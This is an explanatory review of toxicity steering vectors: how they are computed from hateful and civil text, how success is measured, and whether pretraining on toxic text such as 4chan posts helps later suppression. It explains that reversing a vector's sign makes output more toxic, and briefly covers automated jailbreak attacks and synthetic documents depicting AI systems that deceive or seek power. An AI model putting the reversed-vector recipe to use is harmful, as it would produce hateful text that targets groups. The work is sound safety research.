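# Building safety steering vectors from hateful text, and whether to publish the data

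## How a safety steering vector is built, and why hateful text is used

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal computations. Adding it while the model writes makes some behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes that behaviour less likely. Researchers have built such vectors for flattery, refusal, emotional tone, and toxicity, which is the rude, insulting or hateful language that models pick up from the web text they train on. The method takes little compute because it leaves the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged. Researchers usually find the toxicity direction by running the model on hateful text. A researcher who wants others to check or reuse the work then has to decide whether to publish that text, and whether to publish the vector, which anyone can apply with the sign reversed to make toxic output more likely.

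### Activations and the difference of means

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. The model then uses the list from the last layer to calculate how probable each possible next token is. An activation is the list at a given layer for a given piece of text. *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2024) uses the open model Alpaca-7B, in which each of 33 layers has its own activation of 4,096 numbers.

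Steering assumes that many concepts people can name correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that moving an activation along one of these directions brings in more of that concept. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) discuss this assumption as the linear representation hypothesis in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. Konen and colleagues also assume that a model's internal state adapts to the style of the text it processes. If both assumptions hold, a researcher can find the direction for hatefulness by running the model over hateful text and recording its activations.

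The texts for this form the contrast set: one group with the unwanted quality and one group without it. The researcher picks a layer, records the activation that each text produces there, averages over the hateful texts, averages over the civil texts, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation over hateful texts) − (mean activation over civil texts)

The result v is the steering vector. It has as many numbers as an activation, so the two can be summed. While the model writes, the researcher's code replaces the activation a with

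a′ = a + λv

where λ is the coefficient. Its size fixes how hard the push is and its sign fixes which way. With v computed as above, a negative coefficient moves the model away from hateful text and a positive one moves it closer. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, give the procedure in this form and repeat the replacement in every layer for every token the model generates. Other teams change a single layer. Nothing here trains the model; the hateful text serves only as a probe.

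An average over hateful texts alone would make a poor vector. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation as a sum,

x = αf + b + noise

where f is the direction of the behaviour, α is how strongly the text shows it, and b is an offset that the model's activations share whatever the text is about. Averaging many texts washes out the noise and leaves b in place, and b is large. Subtracting an average over other texts removes it. They showed the effect with stories, by looking up which words in the vocabulary of GPT-2 XL lay closest to the averages for fantasy, science fiction and sport. Before the subtraction all three averages pointed to the same words, "unthinkable" and "enormous" among them. Afterwards fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and sport gave "victorious".

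The vector therefore depends as much on the civil text as on the hateful text, and the two should differ as little as possible apart from the hate. If the hateful comments were all about football and the civil ones about cookery, the vector would also encode the difference in topic. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) went furthest in matching the two sides, using pairs of multiple-choice questions that are identical except for the answer letter at the end.

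The technique began with Activation Addition, the method of *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which takes a single pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and subtracts one activation from the other. Panickssery and colleagues judged this unreliable across behaviours and prompts, so they averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Their difference of means has held up well. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares several methods at the same layer and reports that, with negative coefficients, the difference of means beat the others on every dataset.

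Hate may be a harder case than the behaviours in that comparison. *CausalDetox* (2026) argues that a single average ignores the variety in toxic language; a shouted slur and a politely worded stereotype may not lie in the same direction. It proposes computing a new vector for each input from the most similar examples in the contrast set. This matters for publication because such a tool needs the examples, or at least their activations, every time it runs.

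### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose that two hateful comments produce the activations (2, 0) and (4, 2), with the mean (3, 1), and two civil comments produce (0, 3) and (2, 1), with the mean (1, 2). The steering vector is

(3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

Partway through a reply, the model's activation at that layer is (2.5, 1), close to the hateful mean. A coefficient of −1 subtracts the vector:

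(2.5, 1) − (2, −1) = (0.5, 2)

A coefficient of +1 adds it:

(2.5, 1) + (2, −1) = (4.5, 0)

| Coefficient | Activation | Distance from civil mean | Distance from hateful mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.5, 1) | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| −1 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| +1 | (4.5, 0) | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| −3 | (−3.5, 4) | 4.9 | 7.2 |

Subtracting the safety vector moved the activation close to the civil mean, while adding it moved the activation past the hateful mean, further from civil text than the average insult. Both operations use the same two numbers, which makes the vector dual use, meaning it can serve protective or harmful ends.

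Real models behave in the same way. When Panickssery and colleagues added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to Llama 2 with a coefficient of 2, the model praised a plan to eat only dessert. With a coefficient of −2, it advised a balanced diet. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) similarly reports that the same vector can promote either toxic or harmless words in Qwen3, depending only on its sign, though the vectors it studies are stored in the model's own weights.

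Steering a model toward toxicity can also serve safety research. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) computed a toxicity vector from public web comments and applied it in the harmful direction so that the abusive partner in invented chat dialogues would sound abusive. They wanted the dialogues for research on detecting violence against women and girls, where real messages are unavailable for privacy reasons. With the vector switched off, the dialogues' mean toxicity fell from 0.144 to 0.038, as measured by Detoxify, an open classifier.

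The last row of the table shows the other hazard. A coefficient of −3 takes the activation far from both the hateful mean and the civil one, into a region where neither kind of text had put it. Konen and colleagues found that too large a coefficient sometimes produces nonsense. The limit depends on the length of the vector, the model and the number of layers changed, so readers can't compare coefficients directly across papers. To shift the genre of a story, Jorgensen and colleagues used 60 in GPT-2 Small and 3 in Llama-2 7B, whereas 0.15 is a moderate setting for Diallo and colleagues.

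### How researchers measure success

A steering vector has to make the model write less hateful text without making it write badly. The standard tool for measuring hateful text has been Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores a short text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make people leave a discussion. The score comes from a classifier with known biases against some of the groups that hate speech targets.

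Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) turned the score into a test for language models, *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from English web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and kept the first half of each as an opening for a model to complete. The model writes 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective scores them. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the openings. The toxicity probability is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or higher. On toxic openings, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 0.88. On harmless openings it still had 0.51 and 0.48, so about half of them led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries.

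Perspective tends to miss hate that avoids slurs, so a model could do well on this test while writing polite bigotry. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers that gap with 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, 98.2 per cent of which contain no slur or profanity. GPT-3 wrote the statements, half from toxic prompts and half from benign ones. Hartvigsen and colleagues built the collection to train and test hate-speech classifiers, but *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives its prompts to a language model to see how the model continues them.

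These scores are less reliable than they look. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their own judgements on web text but only 0.65 on text by GPT-2, and steering experiments score text written by models. Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving the versions numbers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers, reports that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49 per cent in the number labelled toxic. A newer steering method could therefore appear to beat an older one only because the classifier had changed.

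They also object to circular testing, in which the same tool supplies the labels and scores the results. The toxicity experiment by Jorgensen and colleagues comes close to this. One of their vectors came from Jigsaw's labelled comments, their test prompts came from a derivative of the same data, and the classifier that scored the outcome was also trained on Jigsaw's data. A vector that captured the quirks of those labels would pass such a test. The older measurements will soon be impossible to repeat, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service.

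Researchers also check writing quality, because a model can score as less toxic simply by producing gibberish. The usual measure is perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text; a rise suggests less fluent writing. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, report both toxicity and perplexity, though they train a steering matrix on Jigsaw's comments instead of taking a difference of means. In the smallest GPT-2, steering cut the toxicity probability on harmless openings from 0.52 to 0.13 and raised perplexity from about 25 to 37. Panickssery and colleagues tested for lost knowledge instead, using ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark, and found no significant effect.

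Human readers rarely rate steered text. Diallo and colleagues collected over 7,000 ratings of emotion from 190 people and found that a steering coefficient of about 0.15 strengthened most of the target emotions while keeping the text comprehensible. Disgust responded most strongly of the six emotions they tried. This gives some reason to expect that readers would also notice a shift in hostility, but the study did not collect ratings of hostility.

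### Where the hateful text comes from

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) describes how researchers typically estimate a toxicity direction by contrasting toxic with non-toxic behaviour. This requires examples of both, although some teams have used only civil or affectionate text and a general average.

Most of the examples are web comments that people have labelled. Jigsaw based a public competition on about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform, and Lyu and colleagues drew their contrast pairs from this collection. Other collections come from places where hate is common. Hartvigsen and colleagues list 9,916 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Annotators labelled only 11.3 per cent of the Stormfront sentences and 9.1 per cent of the Gab posts as hate, so a collection of this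 kind can supply both the hateful and the non-hateful examples for a contrast set. Both sets of examples then share the same community's way of writing, which is roughly what the subtraction requires.

A language model can also write the text. In ToxiGen, the best-known case, Hartvigsen and colleagues used a model because it can produce equal numbers of toxic and benign statements about each group, and because it can produce veiled hate, which is hard to find by searching. For 90.5 per cent of the statements in a test sample, most annotators thought the author was human. To generate the toxic half, they gave GPT-3 sentences that people had posted on hate forums and Reddit, then picked the best of its output by hand to use as further examples. Researchers who use machine-written hate do not have to republish real people's posts, but readers in the targeted group still see much the same sentences.

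### Text, vector and code

A project of this kind produces the text, the vector, and the code that builds the vector from the text. A team can release each separately, and each carries different risks. Anyone can read the text, and it works with any model. It can also be used to train a classifier that detects hate or a model that writes it. The vector is a few thousand numbers for each layer. These are meaningless to a reader and fitted to the model they came from, but they are ready to use. The code contains no hateful text and runs on whatever contrast set the user supplies.

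Lyu and colleagues share their dialogues with non-commercial researchers who sign a data-use agreement, give their vectors only to people who justify a request, and plan to make the code public. The effect of restricting the vectors depends on who can get the data and code. Their contrast pairs came from a public dataset, and computing a vector is quick. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor. A capable stranger with the public comments and some working code could make a similar vector, though calibrating it would take further work. Keeping the text private can still work when the vector is public, because there is no practical way to recover thousands of comments from their average. Using the vector also requires a model whose activations the user can change, which in practice means an open model or the user's own.

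The choice of what to release depends on three questions. The first is whether the hateful text is needed, either in the contrast set or earlier, in the web text from which the model first learned what an insult looks like. The second is what harm the text can do, both to the people who have to read and label it and through people who would use it to make a model worse. The third is whether to give it to everyone, only to people who apply and accept conditions, or to nobody outside the team that made it.

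## Training experiments: does meeting hateful text help a model avoid it?

According to the exposure argument, a model must see hateful text in order to recognise it and avoid producing it. Early versions appeared in papers about choosing training text. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large open corpus for language models, argued against addressing the problem of undesirable text by removing it from training data. *KLUE* (2021), a collection of tests for Korean language models, argued that models must have seen toxic text to be aware of it. Later evidence came from models trained with and without such text, mostly during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus.

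The argument combines three claims, and some may be true while others are false. Exposure to hateful text might help a model recognise hate, so that it labels comments correctly when asked. It might help the model represent hate, so that hatefulness gets a clear direction of its own in the activations. Or it might make hate easier to suppress through steering or further training. Developers care about suppression, and evidence on recognition is not enough to establish it, because a model could recognise hate and still produce plenty of it. None of these claims implies that the contrast set must contain hateful text, because a researcher chooses the contrast set after pretraining.

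In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) gave early support to the claim about recognition. They found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models less toxic but also worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. A developer who looked only at the pretrained model therefore had to choose between a more toxic model and a less capable one. But few people use a pretrained model unmodified, and the choice might look different after steering or further training.

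### The 4chan experiment

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested exposure to toxic text together with suppression of toxic output. Earlier work had found that training a model to be polite bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text but leaves them in place. They reasoned that if later training can't remove these mechanisms, a clearer internal representation of toxicity might at least make it easier to control.

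Their explanation turns on crowding. A model has more features to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be perpendicular. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature is perpendicular to all the others, and a value near 1 means that it lies almost on the same line as one of them. Entanglement matters for steering because pushing the activation by λ along v_i also moves it by λ(v_i · v_j) along v_j. If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with some unrelated feature, a push of 10 units against toxicity also shifts that feature by 8 units, which makes the model's writing worse.

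They first tried the idea on toy models whose activations had only 4 numbers. The training data came from 3 artificial sources with 4 sequences each, which makes 12 features in 4 dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot fall below

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) = √(8 / 44) ≈ 0.43

They then reduced the amount of data from one source and trained on each mixture ten times. Features from the scarce source were more entangled than the others, whose entanglement averaged about 0.8, but the gap narrowed as the scarce source's share of the data grew. Toxic text in a filtered corpus is loosely analogous to the scarce source. The artificial features were unrelated to one another, while hatefulness overlaps in meaning with anger, politics and the names of groups, so more data will not necessarily separate them.

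For the main experiment, the researchers trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters (weights), from scratch. The clean text came from C4, a filtered scrape of the web, and the toxic text from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added 4chan text in steps of 5 per cent, from 0 to 25 per cent, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points.

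Adding 4chan text to the training data barely changed general ability. In models trained on equal numbers of tokens, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text and 32.8 per cent when it made up a fifth of the data. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so these scores are weak evidence of what a strong model might lose or gain.

Li and colleagues asked the models whether statements from ToxiGen were toxic, and recognition improved steadily with the share of 4chan text. To study how the models represented toxicity, they trained probes, simple linear classifiers that distinguish toxic from harmless text using only a model's activations. They fitted one to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens; OLMo-1B has 16 in each of its 24 layers. Average accuracy was higher in the model with 25 per cent 4chan text, but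 only by about one percentage point (95 per cent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The more useful change was that more heads reached unusually high accuracy, because steering can be confined to those heads, which limits the damage to the model's other behaviour.

About 6 of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction were toxic in the model trained on clean text, compared with about 11 in the model trained with 4chan. So the clean model did have a toxicity direction, though a less distinct one. The clean text, C4, is filtered but still contains some insults, so the experiment did not include a model trained on text with no insults at all.

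### Steering the two models

Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a form of steering that shifts the activations of selected attention heads while the model writes, to suppress toxicity. They changed 30 heads at weak, medium and strong settings, let the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, and scored the continuations with Perspective on a scale of 0 to 100. They also measured the model's loss on ordinary web text to check fluency. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 2.60 corresponds to a perplexity of about 13 and a loss of 3.23 to about 25.

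| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

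Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic on both collections. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model on both, scoring 16.25 against the clean model's 36.30 on ToxiGen. The benefit was greatest with 10 per cent 4chan text. With more, the steered models became more toxic again, but they remained less toxic than the clean model.

At medium and strong settings, steering reduced the 4chan model's fluency by 2.85 and 3.23, compared with 2.72 and 2.88 for the clean model. If exposure to hateful text had separated the toxicity direction from neighbouring directions, the 4chan model should have lost less fluency than the clean one. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the same nominal setting may push the two models by different amounts, but it does mean that comparing them setting by setting makes the 4chan model look better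 than it should.

The comparison is fairer when the models are about equally fluent. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering have nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). Linear interpolation between the clean model's medium and strong settings gives a RealToxicityPrompts score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so training on 4chan text helped very little on that benchmark. It helped a little more at lighter settings, where the 4chan model reached 20.09 at a loss of 2.65 and the clean model reached 20.41 at a loss of 2.72.

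Li and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that weak steering of the 4chan model beat every alternative while keeping the lowest loss. The clean model had a slightly lower loss under weak steering, and under strong steering it was less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than the weakly steered 4chan model (13.33 against 20.09). On ToxiGen, however, the weakly steered 4chan model was less toxic than the strongly steered clean one (16.25 against 19.82).

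The experiment's design may explain the difference between the two collections. The probes used to pick out accurate heads were trained on ToxiGen statements, so steering based on them would probably work best on ToxiGen prompts. The scoring may also contribute. ToxiGen's hateful statements rarely contain slurs, so a model that continued one with polite bigotry could still get a low score from Perspective.

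Some of the better evidence for the exposure argument comes from methods of suppressing toxicity other than steering. When Li and colleagues told the models to be respectful, the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 46.08 to 24.84, with no change in loss, while the clean model's score hardly moved, from 31.15 to 31.00.

After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, the model exposed to 4chan text had only a small advantage. With 10 per cent 4chan text, its toxicity was 37.62 on ToxiGen, against 39.27 for the clean model. The advantage was much larger after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The exposed model's toxicity fell to 27.45 on ToxiGen, against 38.86 for the clean model, and to 13.02 on RealToxicityPrompts, against 29.67. The clean model reached a similar score on RealToxicityPrompts only under strong steering,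 with a loss of 2.88, compared with 2.73 for the exposed model.

A final test used automated attacks that search for a string of characters to make a model comply with a harmful request. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46 per cent of 200 requests against the clean model and 38.5 per cent against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' experiments show that training a small model on text from a hateful forum can make it easier to make polite later, though the gain ranges from very large to negligible depending on the prompts and the method. The same training makes the model more toxic when it is used without steering or further training. This evidence is narrower than the definitive answer Li and colleagues say they provide on whether developers should filter toxic text.

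### Rewriting harmful text instead of discarding it

Developers can rewrite hateful text instead of keeping or deleting it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and turned passages scoring 1 to 3 into material that explains the harm. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was. They turned passages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and says why, and then into short lessons in ethics.

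They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and gave all of them the same further training in refusing harmful requests. At that point every model refused nearly everything. Then they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to wear refusals away, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
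|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added as well | 25.1% |
| Lessons in ethics added as well | 20.0% |

The model that had seen only the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues attribute this to its lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, which would support the exposure argument. But they also warn that training on the safe subset alone risks losing factual coverage, and knowing less about harmful subjects may make a model worse at refusing. The rows below it fit this second explanation. Compliance fell below the level for unfiltered text once the model had read about harmful subjects in text without hostility. Learning what lynching was and why it was wrong seems to help, and a model can learn that without reading posts by people who approve of it.

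One version of their method does use the original harmful text. They inserted a marker at random points in passages flagged as unsafe, so that the model learned to expect the marker near harmful content. While the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance fell to about 8 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent when the marker appeared only in later fine-tuning. The search procedure accounts for part of the gain, but the comparison suggests that labelled exposure works better early in training than late. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a related effect of labelling in fine-tuning, where four of five prompts that openly asked for a hostile reply lowered the trained model's harassment score.

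Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), members of the same group, then varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They began every run on safe text and added the rewritten and marked material at the start, after 20 per cent of training, after 60 per cent, or never. The model that never received it was again the least safe before further training. The pretrained models that received it after 20 or 60 per cent were safest with ordinary text generation, while adding it at the start worked best with SafeBeam.

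Their linear probes separated safe from harmful text more cleanly the earlier the material was introduced. The models with the clearest separation were not the safest under ordinary generation, and their advantage appeared only when SafeBeam used what they had learned about the marker. Similarly, Li and colleagues' 4chan model was ruder until it was steered. A clear representation of harm doesn't by itself stop a model from producing harmful text, but it can make methods such as steering more effective.

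These experiments measure compliance with harmful requests of every kind, including hacking and fraud, so hate is only part of what they test. Work that looks at toxicity and prejudice more directly is less favourable to exposure. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studied small models trained on a small corpus in which 3.39 per cent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount without reducing bias as much, so the toxicity itself contributed to the bias. Rewriting the toxic sentences reduced bias only a little, perhaps because the model that rewrote them introduced its own biases. The drop in bias after removal is the opposite of what the exposure argument implies, though the study did not test the models with steering.

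The same limit applies to *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which rewrites only the toxic spans in a corpus. It reports that GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.42 to 0.18. Nobody disputes that a model writes more cleanly after training on cleaner text, but the exposure argument is about what happens when a developer also tries to suppress the remaining toxicity.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) comes closer to testing that. It estimates which tokens in the training data contribute to toxic output and suppresses their effect during training. Toxicity was up to 10 times lower than in models trained without this step, and up to 3 times lower than in models that went through preference training or another standard method of control. In these experiments, reducing what a model learned from toxic tokens worked better than correcting it afterwards. But these figures are best cases, and the comparison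 doesn't include a model trained on extra toxic text and then given preference training, the combination that produced some of Li and colleagues' largest gains.

### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological weapons from the training text. The strictest filter discarded 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents. The resulting models did poorly on questions about the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after pretraining.

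These results seem to contradict the experiments with toxic and harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile them. Knowledge, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so a filter can remove it. A propensity, such as being toxic or going along with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge. In their view, a model may need some understanding of a bad propensity to resist it, whereas not knowing a laboratory procedure is itself a protection.

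They present this as speculation, and their evidence for the part about propensities is indirect. They trained no models on text filtered for toxicity, but they attacked the models of Maini and colleagues and found that filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The filtered versions also produced the unwanted behaviour when a prompt contained several examples of it. Even the models without biological knowledge could use it when it appeared in the prompt. If that carries over to hate, a model that had not learned any insults could still imitate the ones a user pastes in.

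*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides a possible reason for the difference. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One method deleted whole documents. The other hid only the medical tokens, replacing each with a blank marker and excluding it from what the model learned to predict. At the largest model size, an ordinary model would need only 1/7,000 of the computing power to learn as much medicine as a model trained with hidden tokens. It would need about 1/30 to match a model trained with documents deleted.

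They then tested whether a model is harder to control when it hasn't seen a topic in training, as the exposure argument would predict. They trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with tokens hidden refused medical questions twice as often as a model trained on everything, and it didn't refuse other questions notably more often. The model trained with whole documents removed learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So in this case exposure wasn't necessary for control, provided the filter was fine-grained enough.

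Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict the findings on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to notice vocabulary it has hardly ever seen. Their probes support this, because the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model can't recognize hate this way, since most of the words in hateful text also occur in harmless sentences. For example, a filter that hid the words in a claim that some group is "taking over" a town would also hide much of local news. The claim is hateful because of how its words combine, and a model that has seen few such combinations has little basis for recognizing them.

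The division is less clear for hate than for biology. Slurs, coded numbers and the plots of conspiracy theories are knowledge in the sense of O'Brien and colleagues, because a person has to learn them from somewhere and many come from a small set of sources. A filter could plausibly keep a model from learning a coded antisemitic phrase but leave it able to express contempt. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how the model is used, because it could neither produce the phrase unprompted nor recognise it in someone's comment.

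### Good examples and bad ones

If a model needs to understand a bad propensity, it might get that understanding from examples of good behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared good and bad examples using text about AI systems instead of hateful text. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on a web corpus, on the same corpus with most discussion of AI removed, and on versions with added synthetic documents making up about 1 per cent of the total. The good documents described AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations, and the bad ones described systems that deceive people or seek power.

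Each test scenario offered two possible actions, one of them harmful. The figures below give the share of harmful choices on questions related to the added documents, before and after fine-tuning and preference training. "Late" means the documents appeared only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining.

| Pretraining text | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
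| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples late | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Unfiltered, good examples throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Filtered, good examples throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% |

As in the 4chan result, models that saw bad examples throughout pretraining started out worse than the unfiltered ones and ended up better, at 26.9 against 34.9 per cent. The gap was similar on a second set of questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. Citing Li and colleagues, they suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target. Timing seems to matter a great deal, since bad examples near the end of pretraining left the model worse even after further training.

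Good examples worked far better than either filtering or bad examples. They worked about equally well with and without the filter, which counts against the idea that the natural bad text was necessary. However, the good documents often described a system that considers the harmful action and then rejects it. The model could learn from them what the harmful option is and that it should not take it, much as it could from the rewritten web text of Maini and colleagues.

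*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found a similar result with text about safety. It compares models trained on 500 million tokens of ordinary web text at the end of pretraining with models trained on safety text instead. Later training eroded safety less in the models that had been trained on safety text. The measure of erosion was 7.2 instead of 11.8 on one set of harmful requests, and 35.7 instead of 51.2 on another. Most of the effect remained when the safety text was used only once, so repetition doesn't explain most of it.

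It is uncertain whether these results apply to hateful text. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so the difference between 26.9 and 30.8 per cent could partly be due to chance. Their synthetic documents also resemble the test, since each describes a choice and explains why the system rejected the alternative, even when the system chose badly. A page of forum insults does neither. Still, the results suggest an obvious alternative to 4chan text, which is accounts of people responding decently to hateful remarks.

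### Small models and a single forum

The 4chan result comes from the billion-parameter models in the original paper, and none of the other studies here repeats the comparison on a larger model. Experiments on the largest models in this line of work, which have 6.9 billion parameters, covered biology and the behaviour of AI systems. The follow-up by Sam and colleagues used models with 1.7 billion parameters and shares its data with the study it extends.

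Model size could change the outcome in either direction. Crowding depends on the number of features relative to the number of dimensions. OLMo-1B's activations have 1,024 dimensions in the set-up Li and colleagues describe. Larger models have several times as many, which would leave more room for a separate toxicity direction without extra hateful text, but they also learn more features, which take up that room. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, the filtered models were slightly worse at telling medical text from other text, and this disadvantage shrank as the models grew. If the same is true of hateful text, a result from a small model overstates how much exposure helps a large one.

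It is also unclear whether the proportion of hateful text matters or the total amount. The best share in the 4chan experiment, 10 per cent, came to roughly 2 billion tokens. A corpus of 550 billion tokens, the size O'Brien and colleagues used, would contain that much if only 0.4 per cent of it were hateful. If the amount matters, loosely filtered web text probably contains enough already, and adding more would not help. If the proportion matters, a developer following the recipe would need tens of billions of hateful tokens for a corpus of that size. Li and colleagues say developers should find the right share by experiment.

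The toxic text all came from 4chan, which differs from C4 in much more than toxicity. It is conversational, full of slang, and heavily political. No model was trained on an equal amount of civil forum talk, so some of the benefit could come from the variety of the text. Some could also come from the extra text, since the 4chan models trained on more tokens in total and the equal-token comparison covers only general knowledge, not steering. Results from an English forum are also weak evidence about hate in other languages.

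A better control would be to pretrain one model on the original 4chan posts and another on an equal amount of posts rewritten to remove the toxicity. Comparing them would show how much of the benefit comes from the hostility and how much from everything else people on the forum write about. This is feasible. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the same corpus, with the aim of removing the toxicity while keeping useful information. The rewritten messages scored lower for toxicity than conversations the language model had invented from scratch.

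## Whether a vector can be built with little or no hateful text

Most language models are trained on hateful text before anyone tries to steer them. In the 4chan experiment, OLMo-1B formed a toxicity direction even when trained on the filtered corpus, though a less distinct one. Finding such a direction may take much less text than forming it. Some researchers have used thousands of labelled comments, and others only a short sequence of offensive words. Several recent methods don't require people to collect any hateful text, usually because the model generates it.

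### Labelled comments

LM-Steer, the method of Han and colleagues, learns from Jigsaw's labelled comments. It acts at the last step of the model's computation. There the model compares its final activation with a stored list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary, the word's embedding, to decide how probable that word is. LM-Steer replaces each embedding e with

e′ = e + εWe

where W is a square table of numbers found by training, and ε sets the strength and direction of the push, as the coefficient does for a steering vector. Training adjusts W until the model with a positive ε finds the civil comments probable and the model with a negative ε finds the toxic ones probable. The toxic half is optional, since the procedure fits toxic comments only when it has some.

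LM-Steer can reduce toxicity with little data, even though W has about 1.6 million entries in the large version of GPT-2. Han and colleagues varied the number of comments from 30 to 10,000 and found that 30 were enough to lower maximum toxicity from 0.527, the score for unsteered GPT-2, to 0.322. Their main LM-Steer models scored between 0.215 and 0.296, depending on size. The small sample made the writing less fluent, and the method needed more than 3,000 comments to balance low toxicity with good text.

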